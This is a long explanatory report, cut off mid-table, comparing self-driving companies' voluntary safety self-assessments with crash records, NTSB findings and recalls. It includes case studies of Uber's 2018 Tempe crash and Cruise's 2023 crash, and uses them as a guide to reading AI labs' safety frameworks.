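# What self-driving companies' safety reports revealed about their engineering, and how to read AI labs' safety frameworks

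## What safety self-assessments are and which records can test them

A safety self-assessment is a public report in which a developer of self-driving vehicles explains how it designs, tests and operates them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, has invited developers to publish these reports since 2017. It calls them Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments (VSSAs) and does not approve or grade them.

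The companies that publish safety self-assessments also run vehicles on public roads, so outsiders can check what a company wrote against crash reports, recalls, federal investigations and lawsuits. The comparison matters beyond cars because AI labs now publish similar accounts of their own precautions, called frontier safety frameworks. A framework is a lab's policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and on what it will do about the results.

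### How an automated driving system works

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings. Software detects objects in the sensor data and classifies each one, for example as a car, cyclist or pedestrian. It then predicts where each object will move, plans a path and speed, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. An early mistake affects the later steps. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, Uber's test system detected a pedestrian but never classified her correctly or predicted her path, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates crashes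 and makes recommendations but cannot regulate.

Engineers and regulators classify driving automation using six levels, numbered 0 to 5, from the standards body SAE International. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines Levels 1 to 5. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both at once, but with either one the human driver must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, and the human must be ready to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system does not need a human ready to take over while it operates within its limits, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. A prototype also counts if its developer intends the finished product to reach Level 3 or above, even if a person sits behind the wheel during tests.

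A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developers intend it to work. When a vehicle leaves that domain or something breaks, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means a safe stop, preferably outside the flow of traffic.

People remain part of the operation even at Level 4. A safety driver sits in a test vehicle, watches the road and takes over when the system fails. Remote assistance staff work outside the vehicle and advise or direct it when it cannot resolve a situation. Much of a fleet's safety depends on how well the company trains and supervises these people.

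### NHTSA's twelve safety elements

NHTSA created the self-assessment in its 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety*, which lists 12 safety elements and encourages each developer to show the public how it addresses them. The agency's 2025 filing to renew the programme, *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, describes the elements again and estimates the work of writing about each.

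| Safety element | What NHTSA encourages developers to do | Estimated hours to write up |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Follow a systems-engineering process, analyse hazards, plan for malfunctions and keep design decisions traceable | 30 |
| Operational design domain | Define the road types, area, speeds and conditions the system can handle | 25 |
| Object and event detection and response | Test how the system reacts to other road users, emergency vehicles, work zones and other foreseeable encounters | 45 |
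| Fallback | Bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when the system fails or leaves its domain | 90 |
| Validation methods | Demonstrate performance through simulation, track tests and road tests | 90 |
| Human-machine interface | Convey the system's state to occupants, other road users and any remote dispatcher | 25 |
| Vehicle cybersecurity | Assess threats, plan for incidents and share vulnerabilities with the industry | 25 |
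| Crashworthiness | Protect occupants in any seating layout, and design empty vehicles that do less harm in a collision | 25 |
| Post-crash behaviour | Return the vehicle to a safe state, for example by cutting fuel or power | 25 |
| Data recording | Store enough data to reconstruct a crash, including whether the system or a human was in control | 90 |
| Consumer education and training | Teach staff, dealers and users what the system can and cannot do | 45 |
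| Federal, state and local laws | Account for traffic law, including moments when safe driving means breaking a rule | 85 |

The list covers engineering more fully than operations. It mentions remote staff only briefly, under the human-machine interface, and the NTSB found little specific information about how to train or oversee safety drivers. The wording is also soft. For example, NHTSA encourages developers to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor a driver's attention. Developers also did not need to wait to test or deploy their systems, according to the summary of the guidance in Insurance Journal's *Automated Driving Systems*.

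NHTSA expects each report to be a "high-level summary" that helps build public trust and lets a company present its approach without revealing trade secrets, but it prescribes no format. It estimates that a developer spends 600 hours on a report, at a labour cost of about $70,600, while one of its own staff may need less than an hour to read it. It estimates that the programme costs the government $256.24 a year.

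NHTSA uses the reports as a starting point for research meetings with developers, and some states review them before issuing a permit. Pennsylvania let applicants for its own testing permit submit the federal self-assessment in place of a state risk plan, and two did so, according to the NTSB. State officials asked all six applicants for more documents or clarification before granting a permit. Six is a small sample, but this is one of the few cases in which a public body examined developers' safety documents and responded to them.

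### The NTSB's two recommendations and NHTSA's refusals

The Tempe investigation led the NTSB to examine the self-assessment programme as a whole. It counted 16 published reports in late 2019. California had approved 62 permits for testing with a driver on board by January of that year, but the two figures describe different groups of companies, so their ratio is only a rough measure of participation. The investigators also found that the reports varied considerably in detail and in the topics they discussed. They blamed the voluntary design, the cursory guidance and the lack of any assessment by NHTSA.

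In a December 2019 letter, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests or intends to test a developmental self-driving system on public roads (H-19-47). It also recommended that NHTSA continuously evaluate those reports and determine whether they include appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of safety drivers (H-19-48). The NTSB reasoned that, because it is hard to develop a standard measure of how well a system perceives the road, anyone judging a company's safeguards had to assess all the relevant safety areas together. It wrote that NHTSA's approval of a company's plan could provide a minimum safeguard for tests on public roads.

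NHTSA declined on 6 March 2020. Its acting administrator, James Owens, wrote that the agency knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective. He called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider the recommendations once there was more agreement. The lack of consensus is some reason to reject H-19-48, because an agency that grades reports without an agreed standard may grade them badly. It is a much weaker reason to reject H-19-47, because NHTSA could have made every tester publish a report on the 12 elements without scoring any of them.

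The same exchange took place when NHTSA renewed the programme. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, commented that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient" and repeated both recommendations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, objected that developers did not have to explain how they would share data that "could validate or contradict safety claims". NHTSA answered that any change would require revising the 2017 guidance, and that no revision was under way.

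By then the agency had seven years of results. It identified 59 companies as active in the field, of which 27 had published something. NHTSA knew of none that had updated its full report, though two had added an appendix. That is hard to verify from NHTSA's own table, which dates only two reports to 2018 and 2019 and leaves another six undated, whereas the NTSB had counted 16 by the end of 2019. Part of the gap exists because NHTSA staff had removed defunct companies from the list. The rest may be older reports that companies replaced with newer versions at the same link.

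As of August 2026, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index lists 26 companies, including Waymo, GM, Zoox, Aurora, Nuro, Mercedes-Benz and Apple. The agency notes that a listing is not an endorsement. It has removed nine links that no longer worked: those of Argo AI, AutoX, Local Motors, Locomation, Lyft, Robomart, Starsky Robotics, TuSimple and Uber. Tesla appears in neither group. The dead links make it harder to check old promises, including those of Uber, the company behind the Tempe crash.

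### Proposals to require a safety case

Lawmakers have considered a more demanding document called a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A self-assessment may simply describe a company's test programme, but in a safety case the company has to make a claim about safety and show why the tests support it.

Two bills in Congress would make safety cases compulsory. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, covers automated vehicles in general. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that manufacturers would have to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026, Briceno (2026) reported in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. Michael Brooks of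 the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told a hearing covered by Smart Cities Dive that the draft didn't oblige companies to submit their safety cases routinely. His written testimony (2026) said the draft also called for less crash reporting than NHTSA already carries out. If Brooks read the draft correctly, the bill could produce stronger safety documents that the public never sees, and leave the public less crash data to test them against.

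The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport funding bill, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for driverless trucks and buses. Manufacturers would have to show, through a safety case, that a vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the House transportation committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. Despite the title, the full House had not voted. In July the committee's chair, Sam Graves, postponed the floor vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that on 18 November petitioners were still urging House Democrats to abandon the bill, which suggests that it was still pending. As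 of June the Energy and Commerce Committee had no bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act, and the Senate's plans were unclear.

The executive branch has moved away from company documents and towards tests. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme that the Biden administration had proposed in its last days. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), the agency did so because companies had signalled that few of them would join and safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme too weak. NHTSA now plans standards for "behavioral competencies", with tests of vehicle performance. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants them final before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency has also begun to upgrade the 2017 guidance. In September 2026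 the Department of Transportation issued a national strategy that supersedes its earlier policy statements on automated vehicles but creates no binding duties, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). No federal rule currently requires developers to publish a safety argument.

### Records that can test a report

The broadest record comes from the **Standing General Order**, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. Its third amended version took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies to the companies named on its service list until April 2028. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company must report such a crash within five calendar days if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deployed. For vehicles with an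 ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including an unverified press report. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, up to a maximum of about $139 million.

Less severe ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle or object. Earlier versions of the order covered every ADS crash, set a one-day deadline for the most serious ones, and required companies to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* for the order that it made the cuts because staff often followed up several days after a report anyway, and most companies contacted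 the agency directly about notable crashes. As a result, outside readers can't directly compare crash counts from before and after June 2025, or tell whether a company with no reports for a month had no reportable crashes or failed to report them.

The order has a larger gap for testing self-assessments, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the automation version, the crash narrative, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. The operational design domain is one of the 12 safety elements. A company can promise that its vehicles stay within their domain and then ask NHTSA to withhold the one field that would show whether they did, though NHTSA can refuse.

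The reports also omit mileage, so they can't be used on their own to calculate crash rates. They don't cover near misses or blocked fire engines. NHTSA warns that companies have sometimes misclassified a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse. The agency still uses the reports in investigations. According to Covington, it opened one into the developer Avride in May 2026 after reviewing crash footage and the reports Avride had submitted under the order.

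**California's reports.** Under the rules that the NTSB described in 2019, a company testing in California needed a permit and had to report its crashes. It also had to report each year how often its system had disengaged, which happens when the safety driver or the system itself ends automated driving. Disengagement counts are a poor measure of reliability. A developer can lower its count by letting the system keep driving in situations where a cautious company would have it hand control to the driver. A company with several layers of protection may report more disengagements because it takes fewer risks. The counts can be used to check whether a company tested in the state and filed its required reports, but not to judge which of two companies was safer. Other states provided far less information. Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the vehicle.

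**Recalls.** Federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles or equipment with a safety defect, and for an automated system the remedy is often new software. Recall filings are useful because the company describes its own defect, with dates and the number of vehicles affected. They are weaker evidence about the remedy, because they record what the company promised to do, not whether it worked. Poor supervision of safety drivers or remote staff may never lead to a recall, because it is not a fault in the vehicle.

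**NTSB investigations** show more of a company's inner workings than any other public record. In the Tempe case, investigators had the system's data, video from inside the car and company policies, and they met with staff, so they could compare written rules with daily practice. Investigations this thorough are rare and slow. The Tempe report came out 20 months after the crash. The NTSB assigns no legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

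**Court files** from lawsuits and prosecutions can contain internal emails and sworn testimony that no regulator has published. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and only a judgment, a plea or an admission establishes a fact. Many civil cases settle before that point, and judges may seal the most revealing exhibits.

### How to compare a document with the record

Most sentences in a safety report cannot be tested against any of these records, so the first step in the comparison is to sort them. Some describe a product, for instance by listing its sensors. Others express an aim, such as putting safety first, that no record could contradict. The rest are testable commitments, which are specific enough that an outsider with the right record could find them kept or broken. For example, "Two trained people ride in every test vehicle" is a testable commitment, while "We supervise our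 test drivers closely" is an aim. The first statement counts as a commitment even though it is in the present tense, because a company that publishes its current practice invites the public to rely on it.

A company's conduct can be used to test a statement only if the company published the statement beforehand. Uber published its self-assessment after the Tempe crash, so the crash cannot show that Uber failed to follow it. Applying this rule takes some work because NHTSA's index has dropped nine links and may show a later version of a report than the one in force at the time. Archived copies with a known date are therefore better evidence than the current versions on company websites.

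Each commitment then receives one of three findings: kept if a record shows the promised conduct, broken if a record shows the contrary, and not checkable if no public record covers the matter. The absence of a reported violation is not enough for a finding of "kept". For example, a lack of reports that a company tested with only one person in the car is not evidence that there were two. Each finding applies only to the place and period its record covers, so a promise kept in California in 2019 may have lapsed in Texas two years later.

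The records are fullest for companies where something has gone wrong, because that is when investigators, prosecutors and plaintiffs examine them, and sorting the records doesn't remove this bias. Broken commitments are therefore easier to find than kept ones, and a developer that never had a serious crash may have made many promises that nobody can check. A count of each company's broken commitments would partly measure how closely it had been investigated.

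## Uber: the fatal test crash and the safety report that followed

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber published its first safety self-assessment more than seven months later, on 2 November 2018, and resumed automated driving on public roads on 20 December. The self-assessment can therefore be checked only against Uber's conduct from 20 December onward, but the crash can show how Uber's written rules for safety drivers compared with its daily practice.

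Most of the evidence on both periods comes from the NTSB's investigation, in which Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, took part. One of the unit's managers belonged to the groups that compiled the technical and operational facts. The crash data are detailed and hard to dispute, but parts of the account of Uber's later improvements rely on what the company told investigators.

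### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 44 mph with one safety driver on board. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then assigned it a likely goal, such as continuing along its lane. The software predicted the object's path from that goal and the object's earlier positions.

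The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes two weaknesses in this method. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It also had no provision for jaywalkers, so it could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

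The labels and predicted paths that the system gave Herzberg changed repeatedly in the last 5.6 seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane | None |
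| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

To predict that Herzberg would enter the car's lane, the software had to detect that she was crossing the road. Each time it relabelled her, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown this. When a label lasted for more than one reading, the software treated her as a vehicle or a cyclist travelling in the same direction as the car. The sensors reported no faults during the trip.

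Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained its drivers for these encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies, but its software could not anticipate jaywalkers. The NTSB accepted that any system in development will misclassify objects, but concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it should have expected.

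### The safeguards that were missing

Uber had also restricted how its system could brake. The software defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When it detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. Uber told investigators it feared false alarms, which would have made the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

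That was a real problem for a prototype, but the rest of the design made the solution dangerous. The car did not alert the driver when the one-second delay began. When the delay ended, the system braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, too late for anyone to act on it.

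The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so it could not have reached full braking in time even without the one-second delay from action suppression. Uber later removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which shortens the build-up to 0.35 seconds.

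The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018) says this was meant to prevent erratic slowing. The NTSB's final report gives a similar reason for action suppression, but a different one for disabling Volvo's system. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands.

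Volvo simulated how its equipment would have responded to 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. But Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, independently recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Given these results, Volvo's system would probably have at least reduced the harm, though Herzberg might still have died.

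Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision that let it run more test vehicles. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and had no colleague to spot a hazard or notice a lapse of attention.

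The driver in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the console where the phone lay. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

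The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. The board also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

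The driver's lapse was serious, but Uber's design choices were no less important. The company relied on one person to catch whatever the software missed, a job that research had long shown people do badly.

### Written rules and daily practice

Uber had not published its rules for safety drivers, so violating them did not break a promise to the public. The rules are still useful for judging the company because they are specific and existed before the crash.

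Uber's phone policy banned drivers from using a "hand-held mobile device" at the wheel of a test car. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* records that trainers reviewed the policy with the Tempe driver in June 2017. Posters beside the drivers' lounge repeated the rule. The driver had signed a general agreement to follow company policies, but Uber had no record that she had acknowledged the phone rule.

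Enforcement was much weaker than the wording. Each car had a camera facing the driver, and Uber said managers checked the video at random. But it couldn't document how often, and it told investigators that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe driver before the crash.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Its disciplinary rules listed handling a phone while driving as an offence that led to dismissal, although the phone policy allowed lesser penalties. Managers therefore knew months before the crash that drivers were using phones, yet in the autumn of 2017 they removed the second operator from the car, who was the person most likely to notice phone use.

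Uber had largely stopped following its drug-testing policy, which required tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after an accident. The Tempe driver joined in June 2017 and never took one. Uber gave no pre-employment test to anyone who started after May 2017. A supervisor reached the scene soon after the crash and could have asked her to take a test, but no one in management did. A police specialist saw no sign that drugs had impaired her. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor in the crash, so the missed tests are evidence only of how Uber ran its programme.

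No one at Uber had the specific job of managing these risks. The unit employed more than 1,000 people, including engineers in a technical system-safety team, but had no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for operational safety. The head of operations was responsible for it but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB found that the company's core values guided safety instead. The report quotes eight, including "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets," and none of them mentions safety. The wording comes from a 2019 stock-market filing and may differ from the version in force at the time of the crash, but no record could show that a company had failed to meet aims this broad.

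### The warning five days before the crash

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers about the programme's safety. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) gives the date and reports that the news site The Information published the email that December. According to Fortune (2018), The Information checked Miller's claims with current and former employees.

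Miller wrote that a car was damaged on almost half the days in February, and that one collision per 15,000 miles was too many. He blamed both the technology and the drivers. Smart Cities Dive reported that he also said drivers had to take control every one to three miles. One car had mounted the pavement and kept driving along it until the driver intervened, and senior staff took no notice for days. Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* adds that the email went to seven people, including the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, and that Miller urged them to put two backup drivers in every car.

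Uber's crash records, which the NTSB examined, are less alarming than Miller's account. They list 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month, excluding the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two. The two accounts may be compatible, because the NTSB's figure excludes damage from manual driving, which Miller may have included. No public record confirms or refutes his estimate of the damage rate.

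The email shows that someone inside Uber had told the head of the unit, before Herzberg's death, that one driver per car was not enough. It does not prove that the executives ignored the warning, because five days was a short time to reorganise a programme with 254 drivers in Tempe alone.

### The external review and the 2018 report

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. The Los Angeles Times reported that Uber said its cars would not return until it had completed internal and external safety reviews and made the necessary improvements. As far as an outsider can tell, Uber kept this commitment. The NTSB records that both reviews were complete when automated testing resumed on 20 December 2018. A later Bloomberg News story dates the return to July 2018, but that probably refers to cars that people were driving manually. It is harder to check whether Uber made the "necessary"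 improvements, because Uber itself decided what those were.

The law firm LeClairRyan carried out the external review. Global Legal Post's *Lawyers report on Uber self-driving safety issues* says the firm examined the unit's safety policies, procedures and culture, and that its report became public on 30 October. Its main recommendation was that Uber develop a safety management system, an organisation-wide set of policies, risk assessments, checks and training. The reviewers also told Uber to appoint a senior manager for operational safety, make unannounced checks on drivers and give them recurrent training.

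Uber commissioned the review, which is a reason for caution, but the NTSB reached similar conclusions about oversight and safety culture a year later, with much greater access to evidence from the crash. The review focused on how Uber supervised its tests and gave little indication of whether the software was sound.

The self-assessment that Uber released three days later was more detailed than most others at the time, especially on the training and duties of safety drivers. It was weaker on software. Its diagram of the development process emphasised fixing bugs found in testing and had no steps for setting requirements or designing the architecture. Uber mentioned peer review without saying what kind, and did not explain how it would validate the system's perception beyond road tests and some simulation. Much of the discussion of system safety described what Uber planned to do.

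These gaps would have mattered most once Uber removed its safety drivers. For the tests it was about to resume, the more urgent question was whether those drivers would catch the software's mistakes. The blogger Brad Templeton argued in *Uber declares itself devoted to safety* (2018) that nobody had a perfect car and that Uber needed to show it had a very good system of safety drivers. Uber's report included statements about its safety drivers that the NTSB could later check.

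Uber committed to having two people in every test car. It renamed its safety drivers "mission specialists" and described a separate job for each of the two. The one on the left "is trained to take manual control of the vehicle", and the one on the right reports problems, according to the AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing*. The NTSB confirmed that Uber went back to two people when testing resumed, and the company kept this commitment during the period the investigators examined. It did so voluntarily, since Pennsylvania's guidance called for a second person only on roads with speed limits above 25 mph, and Uber was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a limit of 25.

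**Automatic braking.** The internal review recommended an independent system that would "automatically brake" when a common type of collision was imminent. The NTSB cites Uber's 2018 safety report as a source for the review's recommendations. Uber kept this commitment too. By the restart, it had changed its radar frequencies, worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority, and left Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking on. The NTSB confirmed the change.

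**Monitoring of drivers' attention.** In a letter to a House subcommittee, Uber (2020) referred to page 56 of the self-assessment for a camera system that "detects a distracted operator". The NTSB found the system in use, so Uber kept its commitment to install it. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. Uber's old cameras had also recorded the driver, but a lapse went unnoticed unless someone watched the footage. Readers can't check whether the new system kept drivers attentive, because neither Uber nor the NTSB published figures on how often the chime sounded or what supervisors did next.

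The investigators also verified changes that went beyond these commitments. Uber moved driver training and operational safety into a separate safety department and hired experienced managers to run it. Drivers now signed the phone policy individually and could spend no more than four hours per shift behind the wheel. Documents showed that Uber was now carrying out its pre-employment and random drug tests. These records are better evidence than a description of the policy, because the old written policy had also looked strict.

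The evidence for the new software is weaker. Uber replayed the Tempe data through a September 2018 version and told the NTSB that it identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before that time and avoided her. The replay shows that Uber had addressed the known failure, but engineers who fix software after a crash naturally make sure that it handles that crash. It is much weaker evidence of how the software would handle situations they had not studied. Uber also reported that ending action suppression had not increased false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, whereas the Tempe car had been travelling at about 44 mph.

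### The 2020 update and the sale

Uber filed a new version of its self-assessment on 28 August 2020. Nat Beuse, head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a former NHTSA official, called it a "complete update" in Bloomberg News' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. NHTSA later said it knew of no company that had updated its full report, probably because NHTSA had removed Uber from its list by then.

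The update described a public framework for a safety case, an independent advisory board and new procedures for safety management. Uber's letter of February 2020 had already listed the framework as published and the board as established, so neither was a new commitment.

The framework also only partly answered whether the cars were safe, because it sets out the claims Uber would need to support but not the evidence for them. In *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*, a set of slides for a federal workshop, Kenner (2019) described the safety case itself as still in development. Publishing the framework let outside engineers criticise the structure of the argument, but not judge whether Uber's software met the framework's claims.

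The safety management system was the most important promise Uber had not yet fulfilled. When NTSB investigators visited in May 2019, Uber's new head of operational safety told them that full implementation could take four or five years. The NTSB described the programme as "in its infancy". In its final report that November, it gave 2024 as the expected completion date and recommended that Uber finish the work. Uber had now publicly committed to a deadline for addressing the weakness that both the external review and the crash investigation had identified.

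In December 2020, *Tenacity and Grit* (Urmson, 2020) announced that Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, was taking over Uber's self-driving unit. This was a little over three months after Uber's updated self-assessment and more than three years before its safety management system was due. We therefore can't know whether Uber would have completed the system, or whether it would have kept two people in each car once it returned to faster roads and a larger fleet. Under those conditions in 2017, pressure to use fewer staff had led it to remove the second person.

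## Cruise: detailed safety reports and a crash it did not fully disclose

Uber published its first safety self-assessment after its fatal crash, but General Motors (GM) and Cruise, the San Francisco robotaxi company it acquired in 2016, published safety reports before Cruise's serious crash. GM's *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report* (2018) addresses all 12 of NHTSA's safety elements, and Cruise published its own report in November 2022. On 2 October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless cars ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Outsiders can therefore compare these reports with how the car behaved and what Cruise told regulators afterwards.

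Most of the evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. Cruise filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that regulated its service (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and GM, examined Cruise's dealings with officials. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but interviewed no regulators and did not judge whether the cars were safe. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and Cruise removed confidential details before publishing the analysis. Both reports contain facts that embarrass Cruise, which makes those facts more credible, but Quinn Emanuel's conclusions about what Cruise intended deserve more caution.

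### What the companies promised before the crash

GM's central promise was to let the cars drive alone only in places and conditions where they could "meet our performance thresholds". The car had to operate safely after any single malfunction, any plausible pair of malfunctions or several with a common cause. It also had to demonstrate safe driving "through a statistically meaningful experience". GM gave no mileage or crash rate for either of these two thresholds. In a June 2018 appendix, it added that it would keep trained drivers in the cars "until they are capable of safe, fully driverless operation". Each test car had two drivers at the time.

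Cruise began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. Nobody outside the company can check whether the cars had met GM's thresholds by then. IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record* describes a comparison with human drivers that Cruise published later. Cruise reported that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment, and 73 per cent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. But the cars drove those miles after Cruise had removed the safety drivers, so the comparison can't show that they were ready beforehand.

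The comparison also depended on Cruise's judgement. Research institutes at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech supplied data for the human benchmark, but the white paper they wrote with Cruise covered only the overall crash rate. Cruise did further analysis itself to decide which human crashes carried a meaningful risk of injury and who had mainly caused them.

The companies' statements about safety culture were mostly aims. GM said it was "committed to safety in everything we do", and Cruise's 2022 report said its goal was to "responsibly deploy the world's most advanced driverless vehicle service". GM's annual report of January 2023, quoted by Quinn Emanuel, was slightly more specific. It called safety "the gating metric" for Cruise's expansion and said that a safety management system supported it. Uber had no such system at the time of its crash. GM again named no level of risk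 that would stop the expansion.

GM was more definite about what would happen after a crash, and made four statements that the October crash later tested. It wrote that the car would generally enter a safe state and typically brake to a controlled stop. The car's data logger would keep its records intact, and emergency crews would be able to talk to remote staff through the car. GM also promised to comply with state and local "reporting requirements related to field incidents and interventions".

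### How the car misread the collision

At 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car, a converted Chevrolet Bolt, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars set off across Market Street. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and its driver fled. Exponent timed the events from the moment the Cruise car struck her:

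| Seconds from impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop | 0 |
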